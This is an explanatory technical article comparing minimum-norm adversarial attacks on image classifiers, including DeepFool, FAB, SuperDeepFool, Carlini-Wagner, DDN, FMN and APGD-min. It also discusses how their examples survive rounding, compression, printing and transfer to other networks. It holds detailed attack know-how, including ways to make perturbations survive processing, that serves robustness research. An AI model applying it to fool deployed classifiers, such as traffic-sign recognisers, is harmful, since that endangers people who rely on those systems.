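In the ellipse example, DeepFool's attack from (1, 0.5) ended 0.447 from the start. Bisection tests these points on the same line:

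| Test | Distance from the original | Class changed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.224 | No |
| 2 | 0.335 | No |
| 3 | 0.391 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.363 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.349 | No |
| 6 | 0.356 | Yes |

Further tests reduce the length to 0.353, and the smallest possible perturbation has length 0.350. If a line crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one of the crossings, which may not be the closest to the original.

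Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a line search to DeepFool on four CIFAR-10 networks, and its perturbations became 15 to 19% smaller.

Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues (2025), in *Improved DeepFool*, tested a similar refinement on two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The refinement adjusts only DeepFool's last step, by adding or removing smaller and smaller fractions of it. On 64-by-64-pixel photographs, the average perturbation shrank by 23% on ResNet-50 and 31% on VGG-19, and on larger photographs by 2% and 19%. The attack took roughly twice as long because the refinement ran 39 tests on every image. Ten tests would have located the crossing to within a thousandth of the last step.

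Mikołajczyk and colleagues also tried damping DeepFool by dividing every step by 1.3. This alone made the average perturbation 7 to 16% smaller but took slightly more steps. Variants with momentum, or with a rule taken from the Adam optimiser, usually crossed the boundary in fewer steps but produced larger perturbations, in one case almost five times larger. Only the ratios in these results are useful, because the relative perturbation sizes on ResNet-50 are more than a hundred times smaller than those in the original DeepFool paper, which suggests that the images were scaled differently. The tests include only attacks from the DeepFool family.

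A line search cannot correct a wrong direction. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d, a perturbation at an angle θ to the shortest path must be d/cos θ long to reach the boundary. This is 10% longer than necessary at 25 degrees and twice as long as necessary at 60 degrees. In DeepFool's run from (2, 1), outside the ellipse, a line search can remove the overshoot and reduce the length from 0.577 to 0.566, but the minimum of 0.558 lies in another direction.

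### FAB: a pull towards the original image

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool but corrects both length and direction. It repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary with every other class, as DeepFool does, and choose the nearest approximate boundary.
2. On that boundary, find the point nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original image. Both points must respect the pixel limits.
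3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, and slightly beyond it.
4. If the class has changed, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. Then move a tenth of the way back to the original image, so that 0.9 of the perturbation remains.

FAB finds the nearest point that is both on the linear approximation of the boundary and within the pixel limits, whereas DeepFool projects first and then clips. FAB's calculation takes about as long as sorting the pixel values, far less than a pass through a deep network. If no valid image lies on the approximate boundary, FAB moves to the valid image closest to it.

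The weighted average supplies the pull towards the original image. The weight on the original's nearest point is

> α = (distance from the current image) / (distance from the current image + distance from the original)

where both distances lead to the approximate boundary. Croce and Hein cap α at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They keep the pull weak because the approximation comes from the gradient at the current image and is most reliable nearby.

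At DeepFool's second step for the original image (2, 1), the current image is 0.113 from the approximate boundary and the original is 0.553 from it. These distances would give α = 0.17, but the cap lowers it to 0.1. DeepFool moves to (1.732, 0.509), while the point on the approximate boundary nearest to the original is (1.668, 0.557). FAB goes a tenth of the way from DeepFool's point toward that one, which gives (1.726, 0.514) before the extrapolation. FAB repeats this correction at every iteration.

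The backward step matters more when the attack starts inside the ellipse, at (1, 0.5). FAB's first iteration reaches the same point as DeepFool's, (1.2, 0.9), because the current image is still the original. DeepFool stops there, but FAB saves this result and moves back to (1.18, 0.86), where it computes a new gradient. Without extrapolation, its second iteration reaches (1.159, 0.816), which is still in the new class and only 0.354 from the start.

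After a set number of iterations, FAB makes a final search along the line between the original image and the best result. It estimates where the line crosses the boundary from the logit gaps at the two ends, assuming the gap changes at a constant rate, and repeats this three times. This search can fail to shrink the perturbation where bisection would succeed. If FAB applied the search to DeepFool's result from (1, 0.5), all three estimates would land just short of the boundary because f curves upwards, so the smallest successful perturbation would stay at 0.447.

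FAB can also restart from random points. Their distance from the original input is half the length of the best perturbation found so far, so later restarts search closer to the original as that perturbation shrinks.

Croce and Hein tested these additions on one MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. A version with the pull but no backward step did better than DeepFool. Among versions with the backward step, adding the pull improved results for the same number of restarts. All the versions used the exact projection, so the test does not isolate its contribution.

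Their larger comparison covers six networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three for a reduced version of ImageNet. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, averaged over the networks and five budgets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. PGD used 100 restarts on the small images and 10 on ImageNet.

| Images and norm | DeepFool | PGD | FAB, 10 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
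| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 58.8 | 46.1 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 56.1 | 44.9 | 36.4 | 35.6 |
| Reduced ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 35.6 | 26.9 | 27.8 | – |
| Reduced ImageNet, ℓ2 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 33.2 | – |

FAB beats DeepFool by 8 to 20 points in every row, but it needs far more computation, since each iteration takes two forward passes and one pass for the gradients. FAB has a large advantage over PGD only in ℓ2 on the small images, and PGD is slightly ahead on ImageNet. However, PGD has to run again for every budget, while one run of FAB covers them all. On CIFAR-10, FAB with ten restarts took about 20 minutes for 1,000 images, and PGD with 100 restarts took almost nine hours for five budgets.

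Like DeepFool, FAB does not depend on the scale of the logits. On one defended CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0.3% under FAB. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, robust accuracy under PGD fell to between 2.5% and 12.9%, depending on the step length. Other kinds of misleading gradient can still make FAB fail, as happened on one AttackBench network, where it scored near zero.

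Like DeepFool, FAB needs the gradient of every logit. For networks with many classes, Croce and Hein propose a version that projects only onto the boundary with one chosen class. It starts with the second most likely class, and any misclassification still counts as a success.

### SuperDeepFool: making the perturbation perpendicular

The smallest ℓ2 perturbation runs from the original image to the nearest point on the decision boundary. If the boundary is smooth and the pixel limits don't interfere, this perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. If it met the boundary at a slant, moving its end point slightly along the boundary could shorten it. This argument can fail at a corner where the boundaries with two classes meet.

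The gradient of the logit difference is perpendicular to the boundary, so an attack can use it to test and correct its result. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues do this in SuperDeepFool:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image until the class changes.
2. At the point reached, compute w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit.
3. Replace the total perturbation δ by the part of it that lies along w, which is (δ·w/‖w‖²) · w.
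4. Stop if the network still predicts a wrong class. Otherwise go back to item 1 from the new point.

The projection in item 3 multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of the angle between δ and w, so it never makes the perturbation longer.

For the starting point (2, 1), the projection shortens DeepFool's perturbation from 0.566 to 0.554, which is slightly too short to reach the boundary. A second DeepFool run reaches it with a perturbation of 0.559, just above the minimum of 0.558.

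From (1, 0.5), the projection shortens the perturbation only from 0.447 to 0.443. The perturbed point is still in the new class, so the attack stops there, well past the boundary. But the perturbation's direction is now almost exactly right, and a line search along it reduces the length to 0.350, which matches the minimum to three decimals. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore add a line search at the end.

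Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show that the change of direction usually matters more than the line search:

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial training, network 1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial training, network 2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
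| Adversarial training, network 3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

On the normally trained network, DeepFool's perturbations are still 78% larger than SuperDeepFool's when both use a line search. On the last network the difference is only 9%, so DeepFool's directions must have been much better there.

The size of the perturbation also depends on how many DeepFool steps come before each projection. On a small CIFAR-10 network, plain DeepFool had a median perturbation of 0.15 and needed 14 gradients. One projection after every DeepFool step gave 0.13 with 22 gradients, and three projections after every step gave 0.14 with 26. Projecting only after the class changed gave 0.10 with 32 gradients. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest that repeated projections can undo the DeepFool step's progress, since each one shortens the perturbation.

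SuperDeepFool's perturbations are still not exactly perpendicular to the decision boundary. The average cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point rose from 0.14 to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on WRN-28-10. A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees.

### Carlini-Wagner: weighing size against misclassification

FAB and SuperDeepFool both estimate where the boundary is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead combine size and misclassification in one quantity, which an optimiser then lowers by gradient steps. For an untargeted attack it is

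> ‖δ‖² + c · max(logit of the true class − highest other logit, 0)

The second term becomes zero once the network predicts a wrong class, leaving only the size term. A separate setting can require a more confident mistake. To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and changes v.

The 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues already balanced the size of the perturbation against the cross-entropy loss, which keeps changing after the image has crossed the boundary.

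The weight c is hard to choose. Suppose the boundary is 0.5 away and the logit gap starts at 1 and falls by 2 per unit of distance. For a perturbation of size t that stays short of the boundary, the attack minimises t² + c(1 − 2t), which is lowest at t = c. With c = 0.3, the attack settles at 0.3 and never reaches the boundary. With c = 0.5 or more, the minimum lies exactly on the boundary. All these larger weights work equally well here in theory, but a large weight makes the misclassification term dominate the gradient steps and can push the image too far.

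Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best weight c for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained to resist attacks often needed larger weights. Because no single value works for every image, the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for c by repeating the whole optimisation with different values. The usual settings allow nine values and up to 10,000 steps for each.

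### DDN: shrinking the radius after each success

Rony and colleagues avoid the weight by controlling the size of the perturbation directly. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image and changes the sphere's radius at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and rescale it to a chosen length.
2. Add it to the perturbation.
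3. Shrink the radius by 5% if the current image already fools the network, and enlarge it by 5% if not.
4. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius, clip it to the pixel limits and round it to whole pixel levels.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run. Its steps resemble PGD's, except that the budget changes after every step.

When the direction is as good as possible, the attack alternates between success and failure. A 5% decrease followed by a 5% increase multiplies the radius by 0.95 · 1.05 = 0.9975, so each pair of steps shrinks it by 0.25% and the search becomes finer. Rony and colleagues chose 5% because 100 decreases in a row take the radius from 1 to about 0.006, small enough to find a one-level change in a single pixel value.

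They compared DDN with the other two attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The sizes are average ℓ2 lengths over successful attacks.

| Images | DeepFool, size | Gradients | Carlini-Wagner, size | Gradients | DDN, size | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.97 | 98 | 1.40 | 54,007 | 1.46 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.180 | 25 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.150 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 0.380 | 41 | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.383 | 100 |

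DDN comes close to the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and does better on the other two datasets, while computing hundreds of times fewer gradients. DeepFool is clearly worse on MNIST, where it failed on a quarter of the images, but on ImageNet its mean perturbation matches DDN's and its median is smaller, 0.27 compared with 0.32.

Rounding may explain some of DDN's difficulty on ImageNet. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.0006. Rounding to whole levels removes any change below 0.002. DDN therefore had to concentrate its perturbation on fewer values, while DeepFool's results did not have to remain adversarial after rounding.

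### FMN: estimating the radius from the distance to the boundary

DDN works only in the ℓ2 norm and starts from a radius of 1 on every image. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), by Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, removes both restrictions. Until the class first changes, it sets the radius to

> ε = ‖δ‖ + (logit gap) / (length of the gap's gradient)

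The second term is DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance, calculated only for the highest-scoring other class. FMN uses this estimate to set the budget, then takes a gradient step within that budget, with the step length chosen separately. For an ℓ∞ budget, the estimate uses the sum of the absolute gradient entries instead of the gradient's Euclidean length, as in DeepFool's ℓ∞ version.

After the first success, FMN stops using the estimate and adjusts the radius by small percentages, as DDN does. The percentage and the step length both decay towards zero, so the oscillation around the boundary dies out. After a success, FMN also caps the radius at the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. It shortens the perturbation only when it exceeds the radius, whereas DDN always rescales it to the full radius. FMN's gradient steps lower the logit gap, which is less prone to vanishing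 gradients than cross-entropy.

A short run from (1, 0.5) inside the ellipse shows how this works. To keep the numbers simple, the steps have a constant length of 0.2 and the radius changes by 10%.

| Step | Radius | Length of the perturbation | Class changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.200 | No |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.366 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.329 | No |
| 4 | 0.362 | 0.362 | Yes |

The first radius is the distance DeepFool moves in one step. FMN moves only 0.2 and then estimates the distance again from a better position, which gives 0.366. The third radius is below the minimum of 0.350, so no perturbation within it can cross the boundary, and the attack enlarges the radius again. If the percentages were smaller later in the run, the results would settle closer to 0.350.

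*HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that starts with an infinite radius instead, so nothing limits the perturbation before the first success.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with DDN, FAB, the Carlini-Wagner attack and a boundary-following attack called BB, allowing at least 1,000 forward passes for each. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, using the same settings for every image gave median ℓ2 perturbation sizes of 0.66 for DDN, 0.67 for FMN, 0.77 for FAB and 0.86 for both Carlini-Wagner and BB. When they chose the best settings for each image, all five medians fell between 0.61 and 0.67. Much of the difference between the attacks therefore came from how well a single choice of settings worked across all images.

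FMN can also compete with a fixed-budget attack at that attack's budget, without being given the budget in advance. Pintor and colleagues gave PGD and FMN 1,000 queries each on two undefended ImageNet networks. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, PGD succeeded on 61.7% of images on ResNet-18 and FMN on 65.8%. In ℓ∞, FMN's success rate was four points higher than PGD's on ResNet-18 and level with it on VGG-16.

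### APGD-min: the same idea with APGD's steps

APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds a changing radius to APGD, a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its step length automatically. It estimates the first radius from the distance to the boundary, as FMN does. It then shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation after a success and enlarges it after a failure. The step length changes in proportion to the radius. At the checkpoints, APGD-min can also halve the step length and return to the best adversarial example found so far.

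FMN and APGD-min combine parts of both kinds of attack. They take their gradient steps and projections from fixed-budget attacks, but set the budget according to where they have crossed the boundary. AttackBench obtained a similar effect for BIM by running it ten times with different budgets, whereas FMN and APGD-min adjust the budget within a single run.

Scionis and colleagues provide evidence that APGD-min is a strong attack. They divided a limited number of queries among several attacks by repeatedly giving queries to whichever attack improved the combined result most per query. With 12,000 queries in the ℓ∞ norm, APGD-min received 7,500 and FMN 1,000. In ℓ2, APGD-min received 2,900, while FMN and DDN received none because other attacks in the pool were more useful. These shares measure how well the attacks complement each other, so an attack that receives no queries can still work well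 alone.

### When each attack stops, and what it costs

The table compares the stopping rules and lists the typical number of backward passes for each, taken from the experiments above and from tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. Each backward pass computes one gradient.

| Attack | When it stops | Result it returns | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, original version | After a set number of steps | The last one | 10 at ε = 8 |
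| DeepFool | At the first change of class | The last one | 14 to 98 |
| SuperDeepFool | When the class is still wrong after a projection | The last one, after a line search | 25 to 67 |
| FAB | After a set number of steps and restarts | The smallest success | 100 to 10,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | After a set number of weights, with a step limit for each | The smallest success | 21,000 to 90,000 |
| DDN and FMN | After a set number of steps | The smallest success | 100 to 1,000 |
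| APGD-min | At a query limit | The smallest success | Up to 500 for a limit of 1,000 queries |

DDN, FMN and APGD-min also need about one forward pass for each backward pass. DeepFool needs far fewer forward passes.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran most of these attacks on the same networks. They also included ALMA, which uses a weight like Carlini and Wagner's but adjusts it during the run instead of starting again for each value. The perturbation sizes are median ℓ2 lengths.

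| Attack | CIFAR-10, normal training | Gradients | ImageNet, normal training | Gradients | ImageNet, adversarial training | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
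| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |

DeepFool produces the largest perturbations on all three networks, and SuperDeepFool produces the smallest, using less than twice as many gradients as DeepFool. SuperDeepFool's advantage over FAB, FMN and ALMA is small, though, and does not hold on every network. On an MNIST network trained to allow robustness proofs, ALMA reached a perturbation size of 1.26 with 1,000 gradients, while SuperDeepFool reached 1.37 with 52.

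The figures also vary between experiments. DeepFool's perturbation size on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network is 0.26 here but 0.19 in the line-search test on a network of the same design. DDN does much better than DeepFool on ImageNet here, while Rony and colleagues found the two about equal on another network. All of SuperDeepFool's results come from its inventors, and Scionis and colleagues did not include it in their pool of attacks. The large improvement over DeepFool is well supported, but the exact order of the later attacks is uncertain.

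The success of an attack with a set number of steps depends on that number. On the same MNIST network, FMN succeeded on 89% of the images with 1,000 steps but only 68% with 100. SuperDeepFool, which has no such setting, succeeded on all of them. However, a user cannot improve the result of DeepFool or SuperDeepFool just by letting the attack run longer.

On many networks the improvement comes soon after the first crossing. Pintor and colleagues counted how many queries FMN needed to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 queries. Under the ℓ2 norm, it needed between 7 and 28 queries on three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, but 94 and 190 on two of the four MNIST networks.

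## What stopping at the boundary does to confidence, transfer and survival

Minimum-norm attacks leave the altered image close to the decision boundary, where the network scores the wrong class only slightly above the right one. A small later change to the image, or a slightly different network, can therefore restore the right answer. An attack that uses the full perturbation allowed usually moves the image further into the wrong class, although its examples can still be fragile for other reasons.

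### Near-ties and confident mistakes

*Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation* applies DeepFool to a photograph of a goose. After the attack, the network gave "albatross" a probability of 48.57% and "goose" 48.51%, so their logits differed by about 0.001. The ℓ2 size of the change to the image was 0.23% of the largest possible change.

A linear classifier with two classes shows how confidence grows beyond the boundary. Suppose the true class leads by 5 logits, and this lead falls by 1 for each unit the input moves toward the wrong class. When the wrong class leads by m logits, its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

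| Distance moved | Lead of the wrong class | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (the boundary) | 0 | 50% |
| 5.1 (with DeepFool's 2% overshoot) | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 6.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 8.0 | 3 | 95% |
| 10.0 | 5 | 99.3% |

The classifier initially assigns a probability of 99.3% to the right class. Doubling the minimal perturbation makes it assign that same probability to the wrong class, and this symmetry holds for every linear classifier with two classes. Fixed budgets often allow much more than twice the minimum. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool's median ℓ2 perturbation was 0.09, while the usual budget is 0.5.

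Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, the variant introduced with the goose example, moves towards a chosen class and can continue until that class reaches a minimum probability. With "mongoose" as the target, it reached a probability of 95.10% with a change of 1.57%, almost seven times DeepFool's. But the two attacks differ in both stopping rule and target. DeepFool could choose the nearest class, and a goose is probably much closer to an albatross than to a mongoose.

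Comparing runs of the variant with and without a confidence threshold gives a better estimate of how much confidence adds to the size of the perturbation, because both used randomly chosen targets. Sizes are again percentages of the largest possible change.

| Images | Size, no threshold | Average confidence | Size, 90% threshold | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.44 | 35% | 2.03 | 94% |
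| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.008 | 53% | 0.010 | 95% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.026 | 53% | 0.039 | 93% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.042 | 65% | 0.052 | 96% |

The threshold made the average perturbation only 24 to 50% larger, so most of the sevenfold difference on the goose probably comes from the choice of target.

Even without a threshold, the average confidence on traffic signs was 65%, well above the 50% limit at an exact tie, so the last step must often have overshot the boundary. The average was lower on ImageNet, partly because the almost one thousand remaining classes can share some of the probability.

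### Rounding to whole pixel levels

Most attacks compute with real numbers, so saving the altered image as an ordinary file rounds the perturbation. Changes smaller than half an intensity level disappear, and larger ones round to the nearest whole level.

For a linear classifier, we can estimate how much of a perturbation's effect on the score remains after rounding the pixel values. Suppose the image is 299 by 299 pixels, the weights follow a normal distribution, and the perturbation points in the best ℓ2 direction. If the perturbation's length is 0.38, DeepFool's average on ImageNet in the test by Rony and colleagues, only about 12% of the effect remains. If its length is 0.91, the average that Carlini and Wagner measured for DeepFool, about 96% remains. Both perturbations would fail after rounding, because DeepFool's overshoot makes them only 2% longer than necessary. A perturbation of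 length 0.91 that was twice as long as necessary would still succeed.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, report that ResNet-18 can be fooled by perturbations so small that rounding partly destroys them, and the images stop being adversarial. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, measured the effect of rounding on several minimum-norm attacks. When they limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to a single weight c and 100 steps, rounding lowered its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 87%.

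Other attacks kept their success rate but needed larger perturbations. On ImageNet, rounding raised DDN's average ℓ2 perturbation size from 0.28 to 0.43. The same paper introduces boundary projection, an attack that crosses the boundary and then moves along it to shorten the perturbation. Rounding raised its average perturbation size from 0.16 to 0.28.

These two attacks round during the run, so later steps can correct the errors rounding introduces. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the result of boundary projection only at the end, the average perturbation size was 1.43, about five times larger than with their best rounding method.

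An attacker can also repair an image after rounding. Carlini and Wagner change one pixel value at a time until the attack succeeds again, and this search never failed in their tests. Bonnet and colleagues instead choose whether to round each value up or down. They use the gradient to estimate how each choice affects the classification, then run the complete image through the network to check the result.

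FGSM and BIM avoid the problem if ε and α are whole numbers of levels, as in the original BIM. Every change they make is then a whole number of levels, except where clipping keeps a value at the end of the pixel range.

### Resizing, compression and noise

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested DeepFool against several other kinds of image processing. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images that their networks had classified correctly, then processed the attacked images in ways the attacks were not designed for. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy, so a higher figure means the processing undid more of the attack.

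| Processing | FGSM, ε = 10 levels | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random brightness | 33.2% | 34.5% | 79.4% |
| Random contrast | 34.4% | 56.8% | 90.4% |
| Random hue | 36.4% | 72.1% | 95.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 52.4% | 96.9% | 98.3% |

A random change of brightness undid almost four fifths of DeepFool's successes and hardly any of FGSM's. After random resizing and padding, the network classified DeepFool's images about as well as unaltered ones, on which its accuracy was 97.3%. In a smaller test with 500 images, enlarging DeepFool's versions from 330 to 331 pixels on each side was enough to restore accuracy to 99.4%.

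Xie and colleagues attribute these results to overfitting, in which iterative attacks adapt the perturbation so closely to one network that small changes to the image break it. The near-tie is a simpler explanation for DeepFool, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also compares perturbations of very different sizes. At ε = 10 levels, an FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 20, which is 22 times the average that Carlini and Wagner measured for DeepFool on the same type of network. The gap between DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack shows that survival also varies among minimum-norm attacks.

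JPEG compression removes small perturbations much as rounding does. It splits the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily because people notice them least, and adversarial perturbations often consist largely of such patterns.

*Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) tested JPEG compression on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack had lowered the network's accuracy to around 10%, and compression removed up to 98% of DeepFool's effect. Even mild compression recovered much of the lost accuracy. Against FGSM and an iterative version of it, compression helped less as ε increased.

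The attacks in this JPEG test did not take compression into account, so the 98% is better evidence that near-ties are fragile than that JPEG is a strong defence. An attacker who expects the processing can prepare for it. When Xie and colleagues ran the attacks against 21 combinations of image size and position at once, random resizing and padding restored accuracy to only 81.3% under DeepFool and 62.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

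*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) also tests much coarser rounding, which leaves only eight levels for each colour value. Cropping and rescaling instead move the perturbation to other positions in the image.

Findings on random noise seem to conflict. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Carlini-Wagner examples return to the correct class soon after the experimenters start adding Gaussian noise. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reports that leaving the adversarial region completely takes noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation.

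Both results can be right, because random noise runs mostly parallel to the boundary. In an image with 268,203 values, the part of the noise perpendicular to a flat boundary is typically only 1/518 of the noise's total length. A DeepFool perturbation of length 0.91 ends about 0.018 past the boundary if all of that distance comes from the overshoot. Noise therefore has to be about ten times as long as the perturbation to have a one-in-six chance of undoing it. Noise of that length typically changes each value by only four or five pixel levels. This estimate is reasonable because Mickisch and colleagues cite evidence that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions, but it cannot explain every recovery. With a flat boundary, noise pushes an image deeper into the wrong class as often as it pushes it back, so it could undo at most half of the successful attacks.

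In the 2020 analysis, targeted examples, which aim for a chosen wrong class, returned to the correct class less often than untargeted ones. The 2015 experiments used targeted examples.

### Printed and photographed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They printed the images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. Software then cropped each picture and gave it to Inception v3.

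For the average case, they used the random samples of 102 images described earlier. They also assembled groups of 102 images on which the attack had worked especially well, meaning that the network gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 80% and did not rank the true class among its top five.

The table shows the share of successful attacks that the photograph undid. In each cell, the first figure is for the average case and the second for the high-confidence group.

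| ε | FGSM | BIM | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% / 49.5% | 71.7% / 80.8% | 82.1% / 93.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 90.3% / 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3% / 14.6% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 86.3% / 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5% / 5.1% | 40.4% / 60.0% | 72.2% / 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the attacks' order of effectiveness at ε = 16. On the original files, the least-likely class method was the most effective and FGSM the least. On the photographs, accuracy was 60.0% under the least-likely class method, 49.0% under BIM and 36.4% under FGSM.

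For both iterative methods, photographing the images undid a larger share of the adversarial examples in the high-confidence group at all four values of ε, while for FGSM it undid a smaller share. Each figure comes from about a hundred images at most, but the consistent direction makes chance an unlikely explanation. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", which are precise adjustments of many pixel values to one another. Small disturbances can ruin these adjustments even when the network assigns high confidence to its wrong answer.

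All three attacks in the test had a fixed budget and none stopped at the first success, so the test compares coarse perturbations with fine ones and does not measure the effect of stopping at the boundary. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to photograph two versions of each image, one made with BIM-A, which stops at the first success, and one made with BIM-B, which continues.

Kurakin and colleagues also applied one change at a time, such as more contrast or blur, to adversarial versions of 1,000 images with ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the successes of FGSM and BIM. For a rough comparison, random brightness changes undid 79% of DeepFool's successes on the same type of network in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

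BIM is also iterative, so iteration alone does not make an attack fragile under mild changes. The difference more likely arose because BIM used a large budget and continued after crossing the boundary, although the strength of the brightness changes may also have differed. Harsher changes, such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, undid as much as 80 to 90% of the successes of the iterative methods, including BIM.

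### Transfer to other networks

Whether an adversarial example transfers to another network depends on the size and direction of its perturbation. Suppose an image lies 1.0 from the boundary of network A and 1.2 from that of network B, and the shortest paths to the two boundaries differ by 40 degrees. If both boundaries are flat, an image moved along A's path reaches B's boundary after a distance of 1.2/cos 40°, or 1.57. A DeepFool perturbation of length 1.02 therefore fools only A, while a perturbation of length 2 in the same direction fools both. If the angle is 60 degrees, the distance to B's boundary along A's path is 2.4, so even the longer perturbation fails on B.

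The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting, κ, for going past the boundary. In its untargeted form, the misclassification term becomes

> max(logit of the true class − highest other logit, −κ)

This term rewards the attack until the wrong class leads by κ. With κ = 0, the reward ends at the boundary. With κ = 3, it ends when the wrong class has about 20 times the probability of the true one, and with κ = 5, about 150 times. The attack still tries to keep the perturbation small, so κ determines how much larger the perturbation becomes to gain confidence.

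Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main comparison of attacks. Das and colleagues did the same in their JPEG test because higher values would have taken too much computation on ImageNet. Results for a "Carlini-Wagner attack" with κ = 0 therefore describe examples that barely cross the decision boundary, and may be a poor guide to how well the attack's more confident examples survive.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analyse what else transfer depends on. They approximate the loss of the target network as linear. If a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε follows the gradient of the substitute network, it raises the target's loss by about

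> ε · (length of the target's gradient) · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. A larger perturbation therefore helps in proportion to its size, but only if the gradients point in similar directions. A target with long gradients is easier to fool with any perturbation.

The same paper contrasts minimum-norm attacks with fixed-budget attacks, which it calls maximum-confidence attacks. Demontis and colleagues use only maximum-confidence attacks because, they write, researchers widely accept that more confident examples transfer better. Their attack stops when its objective has almost stopped improving, usually after about a hundred steps, even if the class changed much earlier. Their experiments therefore assume that higher confidence improves transfer and were not designed to test it.

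Early work also found that examples from single-step attacks can transfer better than those from plain iterative attacks. Xie and colleagues cite FGSM as transferring better than DeepFool, even though it fools the original network less often, and again attribute this to overfitting. But the two attacks also differ greatly in perturbation size, so this comparison does not show that taking several steps harms transfer. The photograph test is fairer in this respect because FGSM and BIM had the same ε. Kurakin and colleagues treat it as a kind of transfer, from the network alone to the network combined with a camera, and FGSM's examples survived better. They also used printed examples to fool a phone app with a different classifier, but reported no success rates for this demonstration.

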